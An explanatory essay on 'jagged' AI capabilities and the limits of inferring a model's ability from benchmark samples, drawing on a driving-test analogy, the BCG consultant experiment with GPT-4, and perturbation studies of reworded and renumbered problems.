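# Jagged AI Capabilities and the Limits of Inferring Ability from Test Samples

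## Inferring ability from a sample of tasks

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities compared with people's. A jagged system succeeds at tasks that most people find hard and fails at others that look no harder, including some a child could do. This matters for testing because developers, buyers and regulators cannot try a model on every task its users will bring to it, so they try it on a limited number and draw conclusions about the rest.

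People have long inferred one another's abilities from small samples of tasks. For example, a driving examiner watches a learner for forty minutes, and the state then lets her drive for decades on roads the examiner has never seen. This inference works because of what examiners already know about human drivers, and that knowledge may not apply to machines.

### Items, populations and scores

An item is one question or task in a test, such as a hill start or a roundabout in a driving test. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) gives the example of GSM-8K, a set of more than eight thousand elementary-school-level word problems. The task population is all the tasks the tester wants to draw a conclusion about, along with how often each occurs. For a driving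 examiner, it might be every situation that drivers in the district meet in a year, with many red lights and very little black ice.

A score records performance on the test items. Ability is how the driver or the model would perform over the whole population of tasks, which the tester has to infer because nobody observes it directly. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, treats benchmark results as inferences that rest on assumptions about what a capability is.

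In its *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have produced a different score. NIST's statisticians analysed 22 large language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. They found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, a learner driver who beats her friend by two manoeuvres on one route may be no better on routes in general.

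A score can also mislead when the learner has seen the test items before. If she has practised the examiner's route many times, a clean run shows mainly that she knows the route. AI testers call the equivalent problem data contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the benchmark's items or close copies of them. Mitchell cites the early case of OpenAI's GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and far worse on later ones.

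### Four conclusions from one score

Suppose that the learner handles 18 of 20 situations correctly. The examiner might conclude any of the following.

1. She will handle about 90% of the situations in the population from which the twenty came.
2. She will handle one particular situation that was not on the test, the five-way junction beside her new office.
3. She will handle a kind of driving that the test left out, such as a motorway at night.
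4. She has no serious failing. She will not, for instance, drive through a red light.

Inferring the 90% average requires the fewest assumptions about the learner. If the examiner drew the twenty situations at random from the population, the average holds, within a margin of error, however uneven her driving is. If she is hopeless at roundabouts and flawless elsewhere, roundabouts will turn up in the sample about as often as they do on the road, and the score will reflect them in proportion. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI models. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of school exam questions should get about 95% on a second sample from the same source. The paper then questions nearly every other inference people draw from such scores.

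An average can mislead when it covers the wrong population of tasks. A courier who spends all day reversing into loading bays has little use for an average driving score based mostly on open road. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes this objection to GLUE, an early benchmark that averages over several language tasks, because an organisation that mostly does a few of those tasks may see different performance. One remedy it offers is to also report the spread across tasks, for example the score on the task at the tenth percentile.

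It is harder to predict whether the learner will manage the junction beside her office. If the examiner knows nothing about the junction, 90% is a reasonable estimate of her chance of success, but she may fail there every time. The examiner would want to know how she did at similar junctions, though that helps only if she tends to perform similarly at similar junctions. Two learners with the same score can differ in this respect, since one may fail every roundabout while the other makes occasional mistakes at any junction. NIST found a milder version of this contrast in AI models. A group of them averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent when given the same question again, but their performance varied more from question to question than on the logic task.

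An average score can barely change while scores on individual items change much more. The linguist Brett Reynolds reports an example in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (2026), a study of how evaluators join one inference to the next. He uses data released by Zhang and colleagues that compare models' results on benchmark items with and without irrelevant added text. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median net change was under one percentage point, while the typical item's score moved by nearly seven, because gains on some items cancelled losses on others in the average. The pairings share items and related models, so they amount to one dataset and not 32 separate confirmations, and some of the movement could be chance variation between runs.

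A driving examiner who tests only in town has no sample of motorway driving at night, and needs a reason to think that skill in town carries over. Reynolds explains the difficulty through the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green. It also fits the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue", which covers green ones examined before some future date and blue ones examined after it. Likewise, if the examiner tests only on dry days, a perfect record fits "she can drive" and "she can drive on dry roads" equally well. Only a test on a wet road would help tell them apart. Reynolds's own example is a model that passes a legal exam in which every question supplies the relevant text. The result fits both "can reason about law" and "can answer questions about a text placed in front of it". The difference would show when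 a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding current authorities.

Passing a driving test that covers twenty situations is weak evidence that a driver has no serious failing. A driver who runs one red light in a thousand will almost certainly pass. In a hypothetical example from Reynolds, a law firm checks 200 AI-drafted memos and finds no citations to nonexistent sources. The true rate of such citations is probably low, but it remains unknown. Failures in a sample are also weak evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), performance depends so heavily on the test examples and the wording of the request that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. A model that failed every test may have succeeded if the testers had worded their requests differently.

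### Where the idea of jaggedness came from

The observation is older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, while it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to us because they rest on a billion years of natural selection, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because we have not yet mastered it. AI researchers call the observation Moravec's paradox, and many repeat it as a rule for predicting which skills machines will acquire next.

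The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has tested the rule. A proper test would plot the difficulty of a broad range of tasks for people against their difficulty for machines. Many tasks would be easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is, and many would be hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Narayanan argues that researchers find neither kind interesting and remember the tasks on which people and machines differ, and that this selection makes human and machine difficulty appear inversely related. He adds that computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012.

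The objection works well against the claim that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, but jaggedness requires only that a task's difficulty for people be a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond is consistent with this weaker claim. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models, although NIST acknowledges that the writers may also have misjudged how hard the questions were for people.

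The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment on management consultants, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier". AI easily does the tasks inside the frontier, while others, "though seemingly similar in difficulty level", lie outside it. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe models that could solve complex mathematical problems yet answer wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied within minutes to point out the earlier phrase, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, documents the exchange. Newspapers, including The Indian Express in 2026, credit Karpathy with the coinage.

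In *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy contrasts models with people. People's knowledge and problem-solving skills, he writes, are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Models do some things extremely well and fail badly at others, and it is not always obvious in advance which. He adds that users can develop some intuition for the failures and that he does not think they are fundamental.

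*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a definition of jaggedness. The paper is by researchers at Google DeepMind and gives their own opinion, not company policy. It starts from a capability profile, which is a model's scores on several kinds of task. It expresses each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average on that task, and measures jaggedness by how widely those numbers spread. A model that beats or trails the human average by the same margin on every task has a jaggedness of zero. Because the scores are relative to human performance, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people in general counts as smooth.

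Morris and colleagues write that with a smooth frontier, one could extrapolate capabilities "fairly easily". On their definition, a smooth frontier means the AI's margin over people is the same on every task, so one test reveals it for all of them. Jaggedness does not necessarily prevent extrapolation, though. A driver who is excellent on motorways and terrible at parking has a very jagged profile, but anyone who has watched her park ten times can still predict the eleventh. Local jaggedness would prevent such predictions. It refers to differences in success between closely similar tasks that remain after accounting for everything predictable about the tasks. For example, she might park successfully in one space and fail in a nearly identical one.

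### The argument from jaggedness

Put as premises, the case against testing by sample runs as follows.

1. A sample of tasks supports a conclusion about untested tasks only if similar tasks get similar results.
2. For AI models, similar tasks often get different results.
3. So samples of tasks do not reveal the ability of AI models.

People who accept the argument may mean very different things by its conclusion. On a strong reading, no finite test supports any inference about any untested task. On a weak reading, some inferences that a tester could safely draw about a person don't hold for an AI system with the same score.

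The strong reading requires the opening premise to hold for every conclusion a tester might draw, but it does not hold for conclusions about average performance. An examiner who draws situations at random can estimate the average even if the situations are not similar to one another. A defender of the strong reading could reply that nobody can draw at random from the tasks that users will bring next year. That is true, but nobody can draw from next year's roads either, and a firm that logs its requests can still sample from those logs to learn about requests of the same kind. Goodman's puzzle does not support the strong reading either. It shows that any finite set of observations fits rival hypotheses, which applies to emeralds and human drivers as much as to AI, so an argument built on it would also rule out driving tests. Reynolds takes the puzzle seriously and concludes that a finite set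 of tests can support bounded generalizations when the evaluator can defend how the items were produced and sampled.

The strong reading also holds only if results on different tasks are nearly unrelated, and there is evidence against this. Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose work Reynolds reviews, compared 591 models on 12 tests. Models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the others, and a single general factor accounted for much of the variation. This finding concerns differences between models, so it helps a buyer choose one but does little to predict which questions that model will get wrong. The factor may also be weakening. In a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and 2024, but 64% once models that reason at length before answering had arrived.

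The weak reading requires only that, often enough to matter, models succeed at one task and fail at another when people usually succeed at both or fail at both. Mancoridis and colleagues explain why this could happen. They treat a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid, and call any such sorting an interpretation. People get concepts wrong in only a few, structured ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone, defined as a smallest set for which any human interpretation that agrees with the correct one on the set agrees with it everywhere. A keystone built for people is a valid test of models if models have the same possible interpretations as people. If models can misread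 a concept in ways that no person does, they may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

To see whether this happens, the researchers asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. They were then tested on using the concepts they had defined correctly. The failure rate was 40% each for writing a new example and editing an existing one. When judging whether an example was valid, the models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. The published failure rate for that task is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.

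The gap is large, but the comparison with people rests on the study's assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it, which is why it counts a definition as a keystone. Some students can recite a definition without being able to apply it. The models are also well over a year old, so the figures don't establish how newer ones behave. Similar failures have occurred more recently. The Indian Express reports that some months after systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a software engineer told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they advised him to walk. This anecdote doesn't show how often such failures happen.

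If the weak reading is right, it first undermines inferences about the five-way junction and the motorway at night, where the examiner relies on skills that usually go together in drivers. It also undermines the inference that a driver knows what a red light means. Examiners rarely check this in an adult who can handle a roundabout, because in people the two go together, but they would have to check it in a model. How long the problem lasts depends on whether models' odd failures follow a pattern, which the premises leave open. If they do, testers could learn the pattern and write keystone questions for models, as they once did for people. If the failures are local and patternless, no choice of questions will show how a model would do on the untested ones.

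## The field experiment with consultants

The argument from jaggedness depends on AI models succeeding at one task and failing at another that people would expect to go the same way. The experiment behind the phrase "jagged technological frontier" was early evidence of this from people doing skilled work. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) ran it with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm that accepts about 1% of its applicants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026. It revises the working paper of the same title (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), and several of the numbers have changed.

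### Three conditions

Of the 852 consultants who answered an enrolment survey, 758 finished the experiment, about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consultants. Each set aside five hours in May or June 2023. The researchers assigned 385 of them to develop a new product and 373 to solve a business case, and nobody did both. Everyone began with a warm-up task of the same type without AI, which gave a baseline for their skill. For the main task, each consultant worked in one of three randomly assigned conditions:

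- no AI;
- GPT-4, through a company chat tool that logged every request and answer;
- GPT-4 through the same tool, plus a prompting overview, meaning videos and documents on how to get good results from it.

GPT-4 was then the most capable model available, and 97.6% of the consultants who had access to it used it at least once. The consultants had reason to try hard because honest effort counted towards their annual bonus and supervisors learned who had finished in the top 20%.

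The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their conditions, outcome measures and main analyses in advance. This guards against picking the most flattering outcome afterwards. However, Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that the registered plan did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail. Preregistration therefore supports the comparison between consultants with and without GPT-4, but not the interpretation of that comparison as evidence of jaggedness. BCG also collected the data and employed three of the nine authors.

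### The two tasks

In the product task, consultants imagined working for a footwear company and had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions. They began by listing at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at an underserved market or sport. They then picked the best idea, described a prototype, named it, divided the market into segments, wrote slogans and planned a focus group. Later questions asked for press-release copy, an inspirational memo to employees and, finally, an outline of a 2,500-word magazine article about the whole process. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the questions followed nearly all the steps that company takes. The warm-up was a shorter version about a new drink.

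The business case concerned Kleding, a hypothetical retailer with separate brands for men, women and children. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants had up to an hour to write him a note of 500 to 750 words that named a brand, defended the choice and suggested ways to improve that brand. They worked from a spreadsheet of each brand's financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. In the warm-up, they had used the same kinds of material to advise him on which sales channel to back: the company's own stores, franchises or the website.

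The researchers designed the brand case so that consultants would excel at it and GPT-4 would struggle without guidance, starting from the cases that BCG uses in job interviews. They made the spreadsheet look complete, but the interview notes held details that, read alongside the figures, led to a different brand from the one GPT-4 recommended. The researchers then pretested both tasks and revised them several times, until GPT-4 could produce good answers from simple requests to the product questions but not to the brand case.

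The two versions of the paper describe this aim differently. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that they designed the case so that GPT-4 "would make an error". In the published article, they write that success with GPT-4 required human interaction and guidance. On the later wording, a task is "outside the frontier" if the model fails when a user pastes in the materials and asks for an answer, so a skilled user might still get the right answer from it.

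### Results

The averages for each group, with times converted to minutes, were as follows.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product task: quality of answers (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Product task: share of the 18 questions answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product task: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
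| Brand case: quality of the written argument (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the product task, consultants with GPT-4 did better on every measure in the table. They answered 12.2% more of the questions, reached the last one 25.1% sooner and wrote answers that graders scored 32% higher. The working paper put the gain in quality at more than 40%, and that number still circulates. *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, from MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the authors, gives it as "as much as 40%". The grading changed between the working paper and the article, from two graders per answer, who were BCG staff or business students, to three business students.

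The size of the gain depends heavily on the grader. When GPT-4 graded the answers, the gain was 17% to 19%. When design students with experience of footwear rated only the creativity of the shoe ideas, it was 12% to 14%. Three of those students then graded all 18 questions, and the gain was 36% to 39%. Consultants with GPT-4 scored higher with every set of graders, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

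On the brand case, GPT-4 made consultants less accurate. The article's percentages imply that 109 of the 129 consultants without AI chose the correct brand, compared with 84 of 119 with GPT-4 and 75 of 125 with GPT-4 and the overview. Accuracy across the two AI groups combined was 19 percentage points lower than without AI. The abstract's "19% less likely" is a mistake, because a drop from 84.5% to about 65% is a relative fall of 23%. The groups were small, so the margins of error are wide. The article's standard errors imply a loss of between 4 and 24 points with GPT-4 alone, and between 14 and 35 with the overview.

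GPT-4 nevertheless improved the writing in the notes. Graders who did not know the correct brand scored the clarity and persuasiveness of each argument, and consultants with GPT-4 scored higher even when they had chosen the wrong brand.

In the working paper, the researchers compared consultants' shoe ideas from the product task, using software that scores how close two texts are in meaning. GPT-4 users' ideas were more alike than those of consultants working without it, and the ideas from 100 sessions of GPT-4 with no person involved were the most alike. GPT-4 would suit a firm that wants a good memo from each employee, but it might not suit one that wants a hundred different ideas. So a task can fall on either side of the frontier, depending on which outcome the firm cares about.

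### Skill and prompting advice

GPT-4 helped weaker consultants most on the product task. The researchers split the consultants who used it into two halves by their scores on the drinks warm-up. In the working paper, the bottom half scored 43% higher than they had on the warm-up, and the top half scored 17% higher. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary marking the article's publication, gives the gains as 31% and 11%.

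The gap between 31% and 11% probably overstates how much more GPT-4 helped the bottom half than the top half. Some consultants land in the bottom half because they had a bad half hour, and they would score nearer their usual level on the next task with or without help. Others land in the top half by luck and fall back toward their usual level. Part of the gap would therefore appear even if GPT-4 helped everyone equally.

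Other studies disagree on who gains from AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of customer-support staff by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which less skilled workers gained and highly skilled ones barely did, and a study of law examinations by Choi and Schwarcz, in which the best students did worse with AI. They also cite an experiment with small-business owners in Kenya by Otis and colleagues, in which high performers benefited from AI advice and low performers tended to do worse. On the brand case, consultants who had solved the warm-up were about 11 points more likely to choose the right brand. That figure pools the people with and without GPT-4, so it does not show whether skill helped consultants avoid the model's mistake.

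The prompting overview slightly raised quality on the product task, but on the brand case, consultants given the overview with GPT-4 were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those given GPT-4 alone. This difference is only suggestive, since one at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the overview had no effect.

The working paper's data on copying may help explain why advice might hurt. The researchers measured how much of GPT-4's text each consultant kept by counting the fewest single-character edits needed to turn the closest GPT-4 response into the submitted answer. They scored the result from 0, when the consultant changed every character, to 1, when the consultant copied the text exactly. Consultants' average scores were most often about 0.87, which a person could reach by changing a few words. Consultants with the overview copied more than those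 without it, and on the product task people who copied more got better grades. The overview may have taught them to trust GPT-4, which helped on the shoe questions and would have hurt on the brand case. The researchers measured copying only on the product task, though, and they caution that a consultant who copied heavily may have spent a long time refining the response first.

### Consultants using a model

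The experiment measured how well consultants do when they have GPT-4 to hand, and this depends on them as well as on the model. Suppose that a share *r* of a group adopted GPT-4's answer to the brand case and that GPT-4 was right with probability *a*. Suppose also that everyone else did as well as the consultants without AI, who were right 84.5% of the time. The group's accuracy would then be

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × 84.5%.

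If GPT-4 was always wrong, the 70.6% accuracy of the group without the overview implies that about 16% of that group followed it, and the 60.0% accuracy of the overview group implies that 29% did. If GPT-4 was right half the time, the implied shares are 40% and 71%. The data fit equally well with few consultants following a model that always fails or many following one that fails half the time.

Harvard Business School's summary attributes the failure to over-reliance on AI. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the researchers randomised access to GPT-4, not trust in it. Consultants with GPT-4 also spent 7 to 11 minutes less on the brand case, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of a wrong suggestion from the effect of less time with the interview notes. Such losses are not limited to language models. Dell'Acqua and colleagues connect this one to older research on automation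 bias, in which people make worse decisions when an automated system gives them imperfect guidance.

Many consultants got the right answer while using GPT-4. For the working paper, the researchers studied how such consultants worked and described two styles. "Centaurs" divided the job, for example by choosing the brand themselves and asking GPT-4 to draft the memo. "Cyborgs" worked back and forth with the model on each step, asking it to check itself and disputing its answers. The researchers were still investigating whether either style improved results, so the descriptions are not yet advice. They do show that consultants with "GPT-4 access" used the same model in very different ways.

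### One task chosen for failure

The experiment had 758 participants, enough to make the averages for these particular tasks fairly reliable. A conclusion about tasks in general depends on how many tasks there were and how the researchers chose them. There was one brand case and one product exercise, whose 18 questions all concerned the same shoe. Recruiting ten times as many consultants would have made the estimate of GPT-4's effect on the brand case more precise, but it would have provided no information about other cases. This is an extreme example of the gap NIST describes between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

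The researchers also picked the brand case because GPT-4 got it wrong. Suppose a driving examiner keeps changing a learner's route until she finds a junction that the learner cannot manage. She has shown that such a junction exists, but with enough searching she could have found it whether the learner fails at one junction in five or one in five thousand. Similarly, the brand case shows that GPT-4 can fail at a task that looks like ordinary consulting work to senior consultants. It does not show what share of a consultant's tasks are like that. The argument from jaggedness depends on that share, because it claims that similar tasks *often* get different results.

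The researchers write in the working paper that GPT-4 was so capable that it was "difficult to design" a task at which skilled people doing their own job would consistently beat it. This suggests that such tasks were not very common, even in 2023. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers needed a task that was hard for GPT-4 but easy for consultants, realistic, short enough to finish in an hour, and clear enough to mark right or wrong. A task that defeated both GPT-4 and half the consultants would not have counted as an example of jaggedness, but it would still matter to a firm deciding whether to use the model.

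To measure frequency, researchers would list the tasks that consultants do in a normal month, draw some at random without first checking how GPT-4 handles them, and have people do each with and without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They call their single outside-the-frontier task "an inherent limitation", but defend it as proof that one such task can do disproportionate damage when people rely on the model too much.

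### How similar were the tasks?

The two tasks also have to be similarly difficult for it to be surprising that GPT-4 helped with one and not the other. The evidence that they were is the judgement of senior BCG staff, who designed both to be comparably complex and to resemble the firm's real work. Eleven managing directors and partners confirmed in a survey that the skills involved matter for hiring, performance and promotion. This supports the claim that the tasks were realistic, but the survey did not measure how hard they were.

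The scores do not show which task was harder, because the tasks were scored on different scales. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4 out of 10 on the shoe task, while 84.5% of those who did the brand task without AI chose the right brand. Different people did the two tasks, so the researchers could not check whether those who struggled with one also struggled with the other.

The tasks differ in kind as well. The shoe questions have no single correct answer, and plausible, fluent text does well on them. The brand case has one correct answer, which a reader reaches by noticing that some remarks in an interview change what a set of figures means. A manager could have guessed in 2023 that a language model would do worse at the second kind of work. A 2024 review of studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which the article cites, supports that guess. It found that AI brought larger gains on creating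 content than on making decisions. If AI succeeds at one kind of work and fails at the other, its ability is uneven but predictable, and a tester could account for this by sampling from both kinds.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about local jaggedness, although it came close to testing for it. The warm-up for the brand case was very similar to the case itself, with the same company, the same sort of spreadsheet and interviews, and the same request to pick one of three options. But everyone did the warm-up without AI, because the researchers needed a baseline, so the study doesn't show how consultants using GPT-4 would have done on it. If they had done well on the warm-up and badly on the brand case, that would have been far stronger evidence that success on one task is a poor predictor of success on a similar one.

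### The claim in 2026

Every result in the 2026 article comes from the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. The new grading makes it less likely that GPT-4's polished prose fooled the original graders, but it doesn't test whether a newer model would solve the brand case. Most of the consultants were early in their careers, and their firm rewards quality within a deadline more than speed. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that the effects might differ for senior managers, or in jobs such as customer service where people gain directly from finishing sooner.

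The researchers do not expect the brand case to stay outside the frontier. They write that "the frontier is jagged, but it is not fixed", and that any task may move inside it when a company releases a new model. They define jaggedness a little differently from people who test models, as systematic differences between tasks in how well AI performs compared with what people would expect from human abilities. Because this definition includes workers' expectations, they could study jaggedness by observing consultants rather than by scoring GPT-4 on its own. They note that industry leaders have taken up the idea, including Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who spoke in 2025 of "artificial jagged intelligence". Such remarks show that the idea is popular but add no measurements.

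If a current model chose the right brand in the brand case, there would be one fewer example of failure, but the experiment's finding about GPT-4 would still stand. The result would not show that the frontier had become smooth, because the researchers adjusted the case to GPT-4's weaknesses and a newer model may have others. To find out, researchers would have to search for failures again with the new model. To learn how common those failures are, they would have to choose the tasks before knowing how the model does on them.

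## Failures on changed versions of solved problems

The two tasks in the consultant experiment differed in many ways, so the experiment could not show whether GPT-4 fails at tasks that closely resemble ones it can do. A more direct method is to change one thing about a problem that a model solves and ask again. AI researchers call the change a perturbation. If the model fails the new version, the tester knows how it differs from the one the model solved.

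### Four ways to change a problem

A study of this kind has five steps.

1. Choose a problem with one correct answer, usually from a published benchmark.
2. Change one feature and leave the rest alone.
3. Work out whether the change alters the correct answer, and check that the new version still has only one.
4. Give the model both versions under the same conditions.
5. Do this for many problems and compare the results.

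All the versions of one original make up a task family. Researchers can compare average accuracy on the originals and the changed versions, or they can count the families in which the model gets some versions right and others wrong. The two measures can lead to different conclusions, as in Reynolds's example, where changes cancelled out in the average.

Testers who keep only the problems that the model solved will see accuracy drop on the changed versions even if the changes have no effect, because some of the original successes were lucky and will not all repeat. Careful testers therefore score the model on every original problem, including those it got wrong.

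Researchers make four main kinds of change. They can be applied to a simple problem about a baker.

| Change | Version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | A baker packs 6 boxes with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 18 |
| Wording | Six boxes hold eight rolls apiece. Once the baker has sold thirty rolls, how many remain? | 18 |
| Numbers | A baker packs 7 boxes with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 39 |
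| Irrelevant fact | The original, plus "Two of the boxes are blue." | 18 |
| Condition | A baker packs 6 boxes with 8 rolls each and sells only full boxes. A customer who needs 30 rolls buys as few boxes as she can. How many rolls are left? | 16 |

When a model solves a problem but fails a reworded version of it, the failure suggests that the earlier success depended on the phrasing. The tester has to be sure that the rewording did not change the problem's meaning.

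Changing the numbers in a problem changes the answer but not the method. A model that had memorised the original answer, 18, would fail the new version, but so would a model that set up the sum correctly and then miscalculated 84 − 45. A tester cannot tell from a drop in accuracy alone which of these happened.

Adding an irrelevant fact to a problem tests whether the model can tell which facts matter. The colour of the boxes is a harmless addition, but "Five of the rolls are slightly burnt" might lead a reader to suppose that the baker has thrown them away. School problems rarely include facts that don't affect the answer, so it is reasonable to look for a use for them.

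A new condition tests whether the model notices that the usual method no longer works. A model that repeats the familiar steps would ignore the rule about full boxes and answer 18. The new problem is also a little harder for both people and models, so a drop in accuracy is evidence of jaggedness only if people's accuracy drops less.

### New wording

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, all from before 2026, on reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They had a language model paraphrase each question and kept the paraphrases that passed automatic checks for identical meaning. They ran the models with settings that remove most of the chance variation between runs.

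Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but for some models the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of its GSM-8K problems in their original wording and averaged 89.7% across all wordings. Its most common answer across wordings was right for 93.6% of the problems. This suggests that when GPT-4.1 missed a problem, it could usually solve the same problem in other wordings.

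Some of the drop may come from faulty paraphrases. People who checked about 1,250 of the pairs agreed that both questions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The few faulty paraphrases this implies could account for a good part of a four-point drop, but could not easily explain why 23% of answers changed.

Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when problems are reworded. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrote problems in emotional language, and 13 of 14 open models did significantly worse on GSM-8K. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3 lost only 1% to 3%. Those losses were not statistically significant, but the models had scored above 94% on the originals, and the test used only 200 to 400 problems, too few to tell a two-point drop from none.

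Rewording can also change a question's logical form without changing its meaning. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families of five questions each. A base question might say that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, then ask whether the ground is wet. One reformulation uses the contrapositive, the equivalent statement that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining. Others use the passive voice, a double negation, or a single negation that reverses the correct answer. A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five versions correctly.

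| Model | Base questions correct | Families consistent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Much of the gap between the columns would appear even if mistakes fell at random. A model with 97% accuracy on every question would then get all five right in only 86% of families, so GPT-5.4's 86.6% does not suggest that its errors are especially strange.

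The models' failures depend on the logical operation involved. GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 98.7% of passive-voice versions, 84.6% of double negations and 72.4% of contrapositives. GPT-5.4 passed all five versions in every family about multi-step inference but in only half of the families built on stacked negations. A tester who knew this could roughly predict where either model would fail. These results show a jagged profile but provide little evidence of local jaggedness.

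High reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model work through a problem at greater length before answering, left GPT-5.4's overall consistency unchanged at 86.6%, but its effect varied widely by type of question. Consistency rose from 50% to 94% on stacked negations and fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", which logicians call quantifiers. Excluding the quantifier questions, GPT-5.4 reaches 97.7% consistency and 99.7% accuracy on base questions with high effort, compared with 85.7% consistency without it.

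With high effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. These made up nearly all of its quantifier failures. Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging, but it could also point to a fault in some questions. In modern logic, for example, "all unicorns are white" does not imply that there is a white unicorn, so a careful reader may hesitate over a question that its author considered settled. Gu and Chen checked the questions but did not have independent raters check them.

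Gu and Chen also did not give the test to people. One of their questions stacks three negations in front of the claim that cats are mammals, and many people would get it wrong on a first reading. They cite research showing that people find negation hard and write that the effect is much larger in models. Without human scores on the same questions, that comparison is weak, and so is the case for calling the failures on stacked negations jagged.

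### New numbers and memorised answers

Much of the debate about perturbations began with *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM-8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models from 2024 or earlier on them, including GPT-4o and o1-preview.

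Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new sets. The drop was clear for several small models, such as Gemma2-9B, Phi-3.5 and Mathstral-7B, and negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b. Changing the names in a problem lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models could not reason logically and were trying to reproduce solution steps from their training data.

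Many of the drops could be due to chance. A model that solves 90% of 100 problems has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a drop of two or three points means little. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the 25 models with a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others, and found a significant change in only eight. That is still more than the one false alarm that twenty tests at the usual threshold would produce on average. The other twelve models may also have dropped, since 100 original problems are too few to reveal a small drop.

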